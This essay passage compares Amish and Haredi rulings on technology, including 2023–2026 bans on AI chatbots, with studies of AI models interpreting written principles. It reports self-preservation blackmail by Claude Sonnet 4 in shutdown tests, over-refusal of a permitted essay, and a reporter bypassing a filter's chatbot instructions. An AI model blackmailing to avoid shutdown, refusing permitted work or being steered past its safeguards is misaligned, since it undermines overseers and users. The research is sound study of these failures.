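Even if a church kept all its young people, this would show that its rules hold people together, which the Amish care about, but not that humility or separation requires those rules. If a church dropped all its limits and its young people were happy to stay, the Swartzentrubers would see this as evidence of how worldly those young people had become.

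### Whether the groups ever shared the same values

A defender of the value-led account can reply that these groups only appear to share their values. A Swartzentruber bishop quoted by Amish America said of the Lancaster Amish, "They're as different from us as you [English] are." ("English" here means people who aren't Amish.) If he was right, we should expect different verdicts under the value-led account.

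The groups' theology provides independent evidence for this reply. Swartzentrubers believe that the more modern technology they deny themselves, the closer they are to God. The Andy Weaver churches also keep technology to a minimum, but they don't think that having less of it necessarily brings a community closer to God. New Order churches teach that believers can be sure of their salvation, a claim that more traditional Amish regard as pride. *Realignment and Division in the Amish Community of Allen County, Indiana* (2013) traces a 2005 New Order split in the county to this kind of theological difference, which surfaced in arguments about home Bible studies, young people's behavior and how to understand the *Ordnung*. The county's Amish had divided in 1909 over steam engines and grain binders.

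The reply is useful only if we can identify the difference in values without looking at the verdicts. Otherwise any disagreement about a device could be taken as proof of a hidden difference in values. Commitment to mission work passes this test fairly well. A church that wants to reach outsiders has a reason to accept tools for communicating with them. The group that Petrovich calls the New New Order emphasizes missions and permits computers and smartphones. The Brethren's New Conference wanted both mission work and the internet, and Chabad uses the internet for outreach. These groups belong to three traditions, and their verdicts differ from those of their stricter relatives in the direction we would expect from their values.

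In other cases, theology is a weaker predictor of which technologies a group accepts. The New Order churches in Holmes County have an openly evangelical theology, but they refuse grid electricity and field tractors, as many of their Old Order neighbors do. Twelve of the eighteen groups in the technology chart belong to what Petrovich considers a single mainstream Old Order affiliation, with similar discipline and a shared identity. Six of those twelve permit milking machines, five forbid them and one is divided. Nobody has identified a difference in belief between the six that permit the machines and the five that forbid them.

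Differences in values can also come after differences in verdicts. Petrovich describes another set of New Order churches, in states such as Kentucky and North Carolina, that permitted tractors in the field and electricity from the grid. Old Order churches broke with them over this, and the New Order churches took up the evangelical theology that now distinguishes them only in the years that followed. Anyone comparing the two groups today might wrongly conclude that this theology had led the New Order churches to accept tractors.

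## Reports of a case still being decided: AI chatbots

Haredi leaders have been ruling on AI chatbots since April 2023, and some Amish people have begun to use them, but nobody knows yet which rules will last. The leaders' reasons are already in print, so neither the leaders nor later historians can change them to fit the outcome, as may have happened with the reasons given for the Amish refusing grid electricity.

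This rules out only one kind of hindsight. The signers of a rabbinic letter give their reasons and verdict together, so they may still have reached the verdict first, as Abraham suspects rabbis did with electricity. Most of the evidence comes from news coverage, which probably overrepresents dramatic bans relative to cases where a rabbi quietly gives permission.

### Haredi rulings since 2023

One of the first rulings came five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On April 27, 2023, the rabbinical court of the Skver Hasidim in New Square, New York, forbade the use of AI "in any way and form whatsoever, even via a telephone." *Hasidic approaches to AI* (Cooper, 2025) explains that the court regarded the new service as "an open internet without any filter" and concluded that the existing ban on unfiltered internet already covered it. VINnews reported that seventeen people signed the ruling,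 including sons of the rebbe. A rabbi's secretary told Shtetl that the matter concerned only New Square.

That June, 25 prominent Haredi rabbis from the wider community signed a proclamation against chatbots. It warned that the information chatbots produce is full of heresy, and that exposure would lead people into "a minefield of danger." Sapir's *Jewish technophobia an old story* compares the proclamation to a ban on the internet that 29 Haredi rabbis issued in January 2000.

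In July 2025, the Karlin-Stolin Hasidim adopted rules that restrict AI without banning it. Israel National News reports that adults may use it briefly to find specific, necessary information, but not for entertainment. Teenagers may not use it themselves, even with a parent in the room. Instead, the parent must ask the question and pass on a vetted answer. The rules also say that nobody should ask AI for halakhic guidance, because it may invent sources.

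On January 4, 2026, Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel, who heads a yeshiva in South Fallsburg, New York, brought together the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas in Lakewood, New Jersey. Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* draws on interviews with three people who were there. The leaders agreed on a communal fast, during which rabbis would speak against AI, and on technical steps to stop people from texting AI services. People whose daily duties ruled out a full fast could fast for half a day, according to Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*.

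The leaders didn't set a date for the fast, and in October 2026 *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) still described it only as planned. Lakewood Alerts reports that the leaders followed up with a second meeting in Lakewood the same week, and later with a gathering of about 5,000 yeshiva students in a high school gym and one for women that drew thousands.

The next major ruling came from Gur, a Hasidic group with communities across Israel. Israel National News reports that senior Gur rabbis released their letter on a Tuesday, probably February 17, 2026, since the outlet published a brief item about it that Saturday. In the letter, the rabbis call AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and forbid any dialogue with it by phone, computer or other means. The ban covers even people who need AI for work and companies' automated customer service. But Gur Hasidim may use some tools that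 only produce an output, such as an image, if the group's supervisory center approves.

In May 2026 the Satmar rebbe gave an emergency address, broadcast live to Satmar institutions around the world. He told his followers to keep away from any device that gives access to AI, including phones that rabbis had approved. He said that in the past families could keep computers and smartphones out of the home, but "this time there is no such solution." According to Israel National News, he also said that anyone who knows of someone using AI must report it to the institution's administration.

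Each ruling binds only the followers of those who made it. Byron notes that other Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood attempt at a ban and argued that AI has kosher uses.

### Chabad's chatbots

A few days after the Skver ban, Moishy Goldstein, a Chabad Hasid in Brooklyn, released Kosher.Chat, a filtered chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. Goldstein, a music producer and educator, told The Jerusalem Post that a friend had suggested making a version that would "mitigate their concerns." Kosher.Chat officially declined to settle halakhic questions and directed users to Chabad websites, but Cooper reports that in practice it answered them.

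Chabad has since gone further. In 2025 its representatives asked Moshe Koppel, a professor who heads the nonprofit Dicta, to build a chatbot that answers from Jewish religious sources. The result was Rav Dicta, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru, which summarized a Times of Israel report. In August 2026 a platform linked to Chabad began offering AI help with Jewish law and practice, along with access to more than 1,000 rabbis (Israel National News, *New AI platform brings Jewish tradition into the digital age*, 2026).

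Anyone who knew that Chabad's mission is outreach could have predicted that it would welcome such tools. This is better evidence for the value-led account than most comparisons between Amish groups, because Chabad's mission was well known long before chatbots existed. But anyone could also have predicted it from precedent, since Chabad already used the internet for outreach.

Chabad's support does not extend to rulings on Jewish law. *AI Paskening Halacha*, an article on a Chabad community website, argues that only a living rabbi can issue them, partly because rabbis learn to rule by apprenticeship and each community has its own tradition. It objects even to AI telling people that something is forbidden, since forbidding things unnecessarily is also wrong. Koppel likewise says that Rav Dicta is mainly for study and should not replace a rabbi.

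### Unfiltered internet, or a substitute for study and company

Haredi leaders have made two different arguments against chatbots. The Skver court extended the rabbis' existing ban on the unfiltered internet to chatbots, arguing that they are another way to access it. Leaders at Lakewood were more concerned with what chatbots would replace.

Chatbots would replace, among other things, the toil (*ameilut*) of studying Torah. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, wrote that laboring in Torah study is the essence of a life based on Torah. A Haredi leader, whom Keene doesn't name, objected to getting a short Torah talk for the Sabbath table at the push of a button. He wants people to open the book and come up with their own question and answer, because "it's not just end result. It's the process."

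The other is human company. One rabbi at the meeting worried that people who get used to a chatbot telling them what they want to hear won't be able to handle friction with real people, which would threaten *shalom bayit*, peace in the home. The Gur letter similarly describes people who have found "a new, available and convenient friend" and become addicted to talking with it.

The two arguments support different rules:

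| Use of AI | If the danger is unfiltered content | If the danger is replacing study and company |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that draws only on rabbinic books | Acceptable | Harmful if it does the student's thinking |
| Friendly conversation with a well-filtered chatbot | Acceptable | Harmful |
| An image generator that can't converse | Needs a filter | Mostly harmless |
| Drafting business emails | Acceptable with a filter | Mostly harmless |

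Kosher.Chat was a reasonable answer to the Skver court, but it would not satisfy the Lakewood leaders. Their argument implies that a chatbot with excellent rabbinic sources might even be worse than ChatGPT, because it would do more of a student's work.

Gur's rules fit the second argument better. An image generator can produce immodest pictures, so a group worried mainly about content would have little reason to treat it more gently than a chatbot that drafts letters. The exception for image generators makes sense if the danger is conversation. Kikar HaShabbat, a Haredi news site, reported in October 2026 that Israel's state rabbinical courts will use AI to record hearings, a task that also doesn't require the AI to converse with anyone.

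Neither argument explains why Gur also forbids conversation with AI for business. Perhaps the rabbis doubted that such conversations would stay on business. Malki, a 21-year-old who left an insular Hasidic community, described something similar in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), an investigation for the Israeli news organization Shomrim. She first asked a chatbot about daily life, and the conversations gradually became more personal, until she was asking how to tell her parents she was leaving.

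The argument from toil is fairly good evidence that the objection to chatbots rests on a core value. Rashi's remark is nine centuries old, so it was not invented to oppose chatbots. The argument also doesn't simply repeat earlier complaints about technology. Sapir's essay lists six worries that rabbis had about printing: poor quality, permanent errors, damaged reputations, wasted time, weaker authority and inappropriate material. The loss of toil is not among them, although the Skver court's worry is.

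On the other hand, critics with no commitment to Torah study have reached much the same conclusion. The anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene that the rabbis were making some of the same objections that appear in The Chronicle of Higher Education. This counts against the boundary-marking explanation, since agreeing with secular professors doesn't set the community apart. But it also suggests that an AI could have predicted the objection without knowing anything specific to Haredi life.

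Even a clear value leaves some cases undecided. At the second Lakewood meeting, Rabbi Malkiel Kotler said that Torah learned through AI doesn't warrant the blessing Jews say before study. A reader commenting on The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva* asked what happens if AI names a Talmud passage and the learner then looks it up. The learner has skipped the search but still has to understand the text. Whether this counts as toil depends on which part of studying is supposed to be hard. Student (2026), an Orthodox rabbi who urges caution about AI in education, draws a similar line. He accepts websites and apps as new ways to deliver Torah because the content hasn't changed.

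Other readers complained that the rabbis were ruling on something they had never used. One defender replied that a rabbi doesn't have to eat a cheeseburger to forbid mixing meat and milk. The comparison isn't very good, because an objection to artificial friendship, unlike the ban on mixing meat and milk, depends on how the forbidden thing affects people. The rabbis therefore need accurate reports of how people behave with chatbots, even if they never try one.

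### A chatbot on a flip phone

Amish decisions about AI are much harder to find. Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (New York Magazine, May 2026) describes a visit to Holmes County, Ohio, where Daniel Wengerd is a business owner and Old Order minister. Wengerd's congregation bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, electric bicycles, solar power and internet access with a religious filter. None of these rules is specifically about chatbots.

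Lewis Wengerd, who is 21, also belongs to a church that bans smartphones. According to the passages of German's article quoted in Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, his employer, a concrete contractor, asked him to research an excavating machine when he had no computer at hand. He called 1-800-ChatGPT on his flip phone and asked his questions aloud, which let him use an AI chatbot without breaking the smartphone ban.

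Both the kosher phone and the Amish black-box phone rest on the assumption that a phone limited to calls can only reach people. A telephone chatbot runs on the company's computers and needs the phone only to carry a voice, so removing other features from the phone doesn't block it. The black-box phone still offers some protection because a work crew shares it and everyone nearby can hear the call, which limits private conversations with chatbots as well as with people.

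The Skver court saw the problem early, and its letter named text messages and "even simple phones." The Forward's *Does the Orthodox ChatGPT think women can be rabbis?* describes FrumGPT, a chatbot loaded with Orthodox texts that was already answering questions by text message. The Lakewood leaders now want phone lines that block AI services. These lines can block a list of known numbers, but someone has to keep adding new ones. Blocking numbers also can't easily enforce Gur's ban on automated customer service, since a company can have AI answer a number that people used to answer.

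Filters on computers have a related problem. A filter can allow a bank's website and block a cinema's because they have different addresses, but a chatbot can discuss both spreadsheets and atheism at the same address. Shomrim tested this at a computer center in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city. The center's strict filter had once allowed little besides email and government websites. The filtering company says it inserts instructions into some AI services to keep conversations within limits, but Shomrim's reporter got past them within minutes. The chatbot described theologies without a God, warned a supposed yeshiva student about conversion therapy and encouraged another to join the army.

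Rules about conversation, like Gur's, avoid regulating the wrong object, but they are harder to enforce. A neighbor can recognize a smartphone, while someone talking to ChatGPT on a flip phone looks like anyone else making a call. This may be why the Satmar rebbe asked his followers to report one another.

### How many people use chatbots

Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access, and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. That would be under 5 percent of the settlement, or fewer than about 2,000 of its roughly 40,000 people. The second estimate covers only people with internet access, so it could miss those who have only called a chatbot from a flip phone. There may be few such callers. One Amish reader commented on Amish America's article that she had never heard of the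 number.

The users whom German met were mostly members of one extended family, and they used AI mainly for business. Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication company employs about 30 people, said that with only a fax machine and voicemail "I'd have to shut my doors." Amish contractors made the same bargaining argument for mobile phones. Daniel Wengerd also used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed that it was too eloquent to be his. She teased him about it but said that his intentions were good.

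Reported use among Haredim is much higher, despite the bans. In an informal 2025 poll by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94 percent of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week, and two thirds asked it halakhic questions. NEWSru's summary of the poll doesn't include the sample size or how Tsuria found the respondents. By comparison, about 69 percent of Israeli Haredim report using the internet at all. Differences between the countries may explain some of the gap, but the more likely explanation is that people who were already online were much easier to poll. The poll shows that some Haredim consult AI about religious law, but not how common this is.

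Shomrim's interviews are more detailed but no more representative. David, a 32-year-old from a very conservative non-Hasidic community in Israel, said nearly everyone there has internet access and uses ChatGPT. Some of his friends removed their strict filters because they made AI less useful for work. If others have done the same, attempts to restrict chatbots have increased access to the rest of the internet. Binyamin Chuta, a Haredi rabbi who strongly opposes AI, said his daughters use it regularly, two of them in graphic design and accounting.

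The strictest bans have come from the communities where AI seems to have spread furthest. As with mobile phones, either Iannaccone's club model or a concern for study and family life could explain this. The Amish of Holmes County may not have had to decide whether to allow chatbots yet because so few of them use them.

### Applying the four tests

The case allows only a partial answer to the first test, whether someone who knew the values could have predicted the verdicts. The objections about toil and companionship were fairly predictable, but the verdicts vary widely: Skver bans chatbots completely, Karlin-Stolin permits limited use, and Chabad supports them. Chabad's mission explains its position, but nobody has identified a difference in values that would explain why Karlin-Stolin lets adults ask a chatbot a necessary question and Gur doesn't.

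The groups agree much more closely on the narrower question of whether AI may decide halakha. Karlin-Stolin warns against asking it, and both the Chabad article and Koppel insist on a living rabbi. *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026) reports that Aharon Harel, a rabbi who uses AI almost daily, also denies it halakhic authority. The value-led account predicts this convergence among groups that share a belief in rabbinic tradition. However, most of these people are rabbis, who have an obvious interest in the answer, and they have had three years to read one another's opinions. The lay people in Tsuria's poll who ask AI about halakha may disagree with them.

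It is too early to know whether members will endorse the rules later. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old relative of Lewis who sells chickens and manages property, already approves of one limit. Harrison Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that Wengerd told German he can't lie in bed asking "Chat stuff," and goes home to ride a horse or feed chickens instead. The separation of work and home, which Amish churches developed for earlier devices, seems to suit him here too. David's friends, who removed their filters, came closer to rejecting the limits set for them.

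It is also too early to tell whether the values themselves will change. David described a meeting at which a leading rabbi told the community that banning the internet was no longer possible. The head of the yeshiva then distinguished between using it to earn a living and using it for shopping, and said that a home with internet was still not the ideal. So far, the leaders seem to have relaxed the rule but kept the value.

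The explanations do make different predictions about the next few years. Keene doubts that Hasidic leaders can ban AI completely, since they couldn't ban the internet. If precedent and bargaining are the main influences, rabbis will approve filtered chatbots for work, and Gur will eventually allow them too. Keene found some movement in that direction. Haredi leaders told him that AI would become unavoidable in online business, and a Hasidic newspaper had run an ad for an AI seminar. If values are the main influence, these communities may still permit chatbots for work, but they will keep resisting AI in Torah study and as a companion, even when the filters work well.

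We can test the reasons for refusing AI's halakhic answers in a similar way. Karlin-Stolin's warning about invented sources resembles the early Amish complaint that tractors packed down the soil, because both concern faults that engineers can fix. Chuta expects AI to improve but still objects, because he thinks it will list every opinion and let people choose the easiest, whereas a rabbi tells them what to do. If Karlin-Stolin keeps its rule after chatbots stop inventing sources, its leaders probably shared Chuta's concern all along or have adopted it since.

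## Experiments: AI models applying written principles to new cases

Some AI developers now give their models a written statement of principles and expect them to apply it to cases that its writers didn't foresee. This lets researchers study value extrapolation through experiments that nobody can run on an Amish church. They can give the same text to a dozen models, change a few words of it, or ask one model the same question three times.

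### Principles written for models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its written principles a constitution. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first used one. A model wrote an answer, and a copy of the model criticized it using one principle drawn at random, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say." The first model then revised its answer, and Anthropic trained a new model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better. In both stages, a model decided what the principle meant in each case.

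OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized it around five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend. The other four are limiting harm, being honest about what the model knows and does, helping people make their own choices, and caring about those affected. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired much of its detailed style guidance. The company also added a section on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence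 of what people want.

One stated aim of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is for models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations, which is nearly the definition of value extrapolation. This is much narrower than CEV, though. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The Spec's aims also include protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, so some bargaining over its contents took place before any model applied it.

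The October change may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI says current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

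### One text, several readings

He and colleagues begin with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The researchers told GPT-4 that it operated an elevator in a city under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and that a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown wanted to go to the lobby. The model shut the doors and locked them in. When the researchers later said that some time had passed, it let the couple out because holding them longer might do more harm than good. The first law could support either decision.

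To measure such differences, the researchers rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, each as a rule. Five openly available models then judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit," this happened in more than 85 percent.

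One dissenter is enough to break unanimity among five judges, and without unanimity at most 6 of the 10 possible pairs agree. If the judges fail to be unanimous half the time, two chosen at random agree at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 percent of the time. If they fail 85 percent of the time, the maximum is 66 percent. So on the two most disputed rules, the models disagreed at least as much as Amish churches do about rototillers.

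Some of this disagreement probably has little to do with values. Anthropic's original method didn't check whether a principle applied to a conversation. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, but most requests for help with an essay or a recipe have nothing to do with torture, so a good answer neither opposes nor promotes it. The researchers had a model reword the rule so that a response must not "promote or condone" torture. Another model then applied both versions using twelve reading strategies borrowed from how judges read statutes. The entropy of its verdicts is zero when all twelve readings agree and highest when they split evenly. On average, it fell from 0.265 with the original wording to 0.027 with the new one.

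Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wording saw no substantial change in meaning. But a duty to oppose something requires more than a duty not to support it. If a church replaced the first kind of duty with the second, its members would argue less partly because the rules required less of them.

Another remedy was to leave the rule unchanged and tell all five models how to interpret it, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. This usually reduced disagreement, but only a few of the twelve interpretive strategies helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

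Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where principles conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in ordinary use. For each pair, a model wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values. In one request, a user about to face the company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50 percent. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and the researchers scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value. In more than 70,000 of about 300,000 cases, the scores of most models diverged substantially.

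The researchers designed these requests to be hard, and different companies train their models on different principles, so the total doesn't show how much any one text leaves open. The five OpenAI models are a better test, because the company trains them all to follow the same Spec. They still disagreed strongly in more than 26,000 cases, though their differences in size and ability could explain some of that.

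The most informative result comes from three models that each read the complete Spec and judged whether 5,000 responses complied with it.

| Judges | Agreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 68% | 51% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 51% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 54% |

The last column shows how often two judges would agree if each objected to its usual share of responses, chosen at random. The Spec does guide the judges, but it leaves a lot to their discretion.

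One of their disagreements concerned a parent who wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change because these conflicted with the family's beliefs. The o3 model accepted the response because it contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that deliberately leaving out well-established theories violated the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. Both models had the same text and facts, as Auerbach and the Chazon Ish did when they disagreed about the fan.

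Agreement among models can also be misleading. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusals violated the Spec, which called for presenting views from any point on a spectrum of opinion and included a similar example about a tobacco company's business plan. If they are right, something other than the Spec led the models to refuse, but an observer who saw only the unanimous refusals would probably have attributed them to the Spec.

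### Training on cases and training on reasons

A developer can teach a principle through examples of correct behavior or through the reasons behind it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas, including one where the model could avoid shutdown by blackmailing someone over an affair. The model misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across three such tests.

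The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. This reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

They then tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The AI itself never faces a dilemma in these conversations, but they worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the test, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Most of the effect depended on having Claude rewrite each reply to fit the relevant section of the constitution. Without that step, the model still misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

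Examples alone work like precedents, and in this experiment they carried over to new cases less well than examples with reasons did. But the instructions that produced the best examples also told the AI to be transparent and to leave final decisions to humans, so the improvement may have come partly from better conduct in the examples.

A more important limit is that nobody at Anthropic doubted that blackmail was wrong. The experiment tested whether a model does what a settled principle plainly requires in an unfamiliar setting. This is more like asking whether an Amish contractor will obey his church's phone rule on a distant building site than what the rule should be.

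Even for settled principles, success in one experiment may not generalize far. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of their separate audits, and they warn that their evaluations cover only some of the ways a model could fail. They also found that models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Some of the training may therefore have taught them to describe Claude's values without adopting them.

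### The rabbinate's examinations

Kipa's *הבינה המלאכותית נבחנה במבחני הרבנות* (2026) describes how HalachaBench, a project by two engineers, tested AI models on questions from the ordination examinations of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. The 60 questions came from five exam papers set in autumn 2026, on menstrual purity, marriage, ritual baths, prayer and blessings, and the agricultural commandments. Each model answered every question three times, without books or internet access.

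On the HalachaBench rabbinical exam, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 79.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-6 Astra (73.3) and GPT-6.1 Sol (72.8). NEWSru.co.il's *Авторы проекта HalachaBench рассказали о том, как ИИ проходил экзамен на раввина* (2026) reports that the models couldn't have memorized the answers, because the Rabbinate published the questions after the models were trained. The models did worst on marital intimacy and family purity, and best on prayer and tithes, where the law has a more formal, mathematical structure.

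The Rabbinate has no official answer key, so Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the marking scheme and GPT-6 Astra graded the answers. These two models also came first and second. The organizers checked about 2,000 of the scheme's sources against Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, and compared grades from different systems, but no rabbi reviewed the scheme or the answers. If Fable made a mistake in the scheme, it would have earned credit for repeating it in its answers. This is a good reason to doubt the ranking, but a weaker one to doubt that the models know a lot of Jewish law, since Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored 64.4.

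Rabbi Avraham Stav called the results fascinating and wanted to know how the models would do with books and the internet. He pointed out that he doesn't need the models to answer him on the Sabbath, as he does with human rabbis.

### Settled law and open cases

The marking scheme listed the views of medieval authorities, the sources and the required ruling. Examiners can require a particular ruling only where rabbis have largely settled the matter or where the examiners have chosen a side. In the lesson that Amar reported, Rabbi Harel divides halakhic work into four tasks, and an answer key can test some of them much better than others.

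| Task | Example | What an answer key can test | Harel's view of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providing information | What the Chazon Ish wrote about the plasterer's pole | Nearly everything | Useful, if the rabbi checks the sources in the books |
| Deciding between opinions | Whether to follow Auerbach or Feinstein on hearing aids | Whether the model knows which view a community follows | Should not decide |
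| Applying the law | Whether a sick flock justifies telephoning a vet on the Sabbath | Cases like those that rabbis have already decided | A starting point |
| Making a new ruling | Whether to permit the KosherSwitch in 2015 | Nothing until rabbis have ruled | A starting point |

A model could earn full marks today for explaining the dispute over the fan and the accepted practice. Before that practice existed, no exam could have included the answer needed by someone asking a rabbi about fans.

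One of Harel's two objections to letting AI issue halakhic rulings is that it makes things up. It has referred him to responsa that don't exist, and he says this kind of fabrication happens almost every time he asks a complex question. Two articles in the Torah journal *Techumin* disagree about whether AI could ever become a halakhic authority, but according to Harel both say that nobody should rely on it for rulings yet.

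His other objection would remain even if engineers solved that problem. A halakhic authority needs knowledge and reasoning skill, but also a tradition received from teachers, an understanding of real circumstances, humility and reverence for Heaven. "Even when AI no longer lies, it will not have reverence for Heaven," he said. He is afraid of giving a wrong answer when people bring him a question.

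A developer could answer part of Harel's objection by showing that a model makes fewer mistakes than a frightened rabbi, but the objection is also about who has the standing to rule, which test scores don't measure. Even a model that correctly predicted every ruling Harel would give would have no authority to issue one. Similarly, an AI could work out exactly what an Amish district's values imply about smartphones, but its answer would not replace the district's vote. David Bashevkin, who interviewed the HalachaBench engineers on his podcast, adds that a rabbi rules in dialogue with the community and considers the questioner's circumstances.

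Harel himself has used AI more modestly. When someone asked him a question that the *Shulchan Aruch*, the standard sixteenth-century code, doesn't explicitly discuss, AI gave him a useful first direction. He then pursued it in the writings of earlier and later authorities and with another rabbi. This is only one anecdote, but unlike the examination, it concerns a question without a ready answer.

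### Predicting a community's verdict

None of these experiments asked a model to predict what a community would decide about a new technology. The closest comparison, *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues, 2026), studied people instead of models. The researchers interviewed eight theologians who specialize in Catholic Social Teaching and eight software engineers with no strong religious affiliation. They gave both groups six principles from that tradition, such as solidarity and care for creation, and asked them to choose the designs that embodied each principle from a list of designs for social media and AI models.

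The engineers and theologians often gave similar answers. Where they differed, the theologians understood the principle more broadly, but the engineers hadn't misunderstood it. This suggests that outsiders can apply a written principle fairly well. However, earlier researchers had derived the designs from the same six principles, which made matches easier to find. Conwill and colleagues also compared the groups only with each other, not with any decision by the church.

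A direct test would need verdicts that weren't in the model's training data. If that data includes the literature about the Amish, asking what they decided about telephones would mostly test recall. HalachaBench avoided this by using new questions. Researchers could do the same with the next Hasidic rules on AI, or with Amish districts that haven't decided about smartphones yet.

Researchers could give one copy of a model only the community's values and a description of the device. Other copies would also get the neighbors' rules, what the community would lose by refusing the device, or the community's earlier decisions. If none of these additions improved the predictions much, that would support the view that the community's values mainly determine its decisions. The model's general knowledge of these communities would be hard to exclude, so the researchers might have to disguise the community's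 identity.

### Readers without a congregation

Like the churches, the models reach different verdicts even when they share a text and the relevant facts. They also fall into groups somewhat like church affiliations. Zhang and colleagues found that when the principles gave ambiguous guidance, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models stressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favored efficiency.

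The resemblance ends once someone has reached a verdict. When an Amish man starts using a chainsaw, his neighbors notice, and the church can accept or forbid it at the next review. A model that interprets a principle in a private conversation has no congregation to accept or reverse its verdict. A paper by He and colleagues similarly compares models with courts, which have appeals, binding precedents and records of what lawmakers intended. Training a model on AI judgments has no comparable safeguards, so a strange reading of a principle can shape the next model before anyone has reviewed that reading.

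The developer can rewrite the principles, as OpenAI did in October, but the people who use the model don't vote on them. Anthropic once came closer to consulting a congregation when it asked about 1,000 American adults how an AI should behave. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them. Some proposals conflicted, and the organizers had to filter them. The participants voted only on the principles, not on how a model later applied them.

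A model also has no livelihood to lose by refusing a request and no need to look different from its neighbors. It therefore has less reason than a church to bargain or mark boundaries, apart from whatever its developer has written into the principles or the training. This might help it apply values more faithfully, but it also doesn't experience the results of its decisions. By the time the Amish churches of Allen County allowed milking machines, most families had left farming, and the churches could see this for themselves. A model that makes the same kind of mistake will repeat it in the next conversation unless its developers notice.
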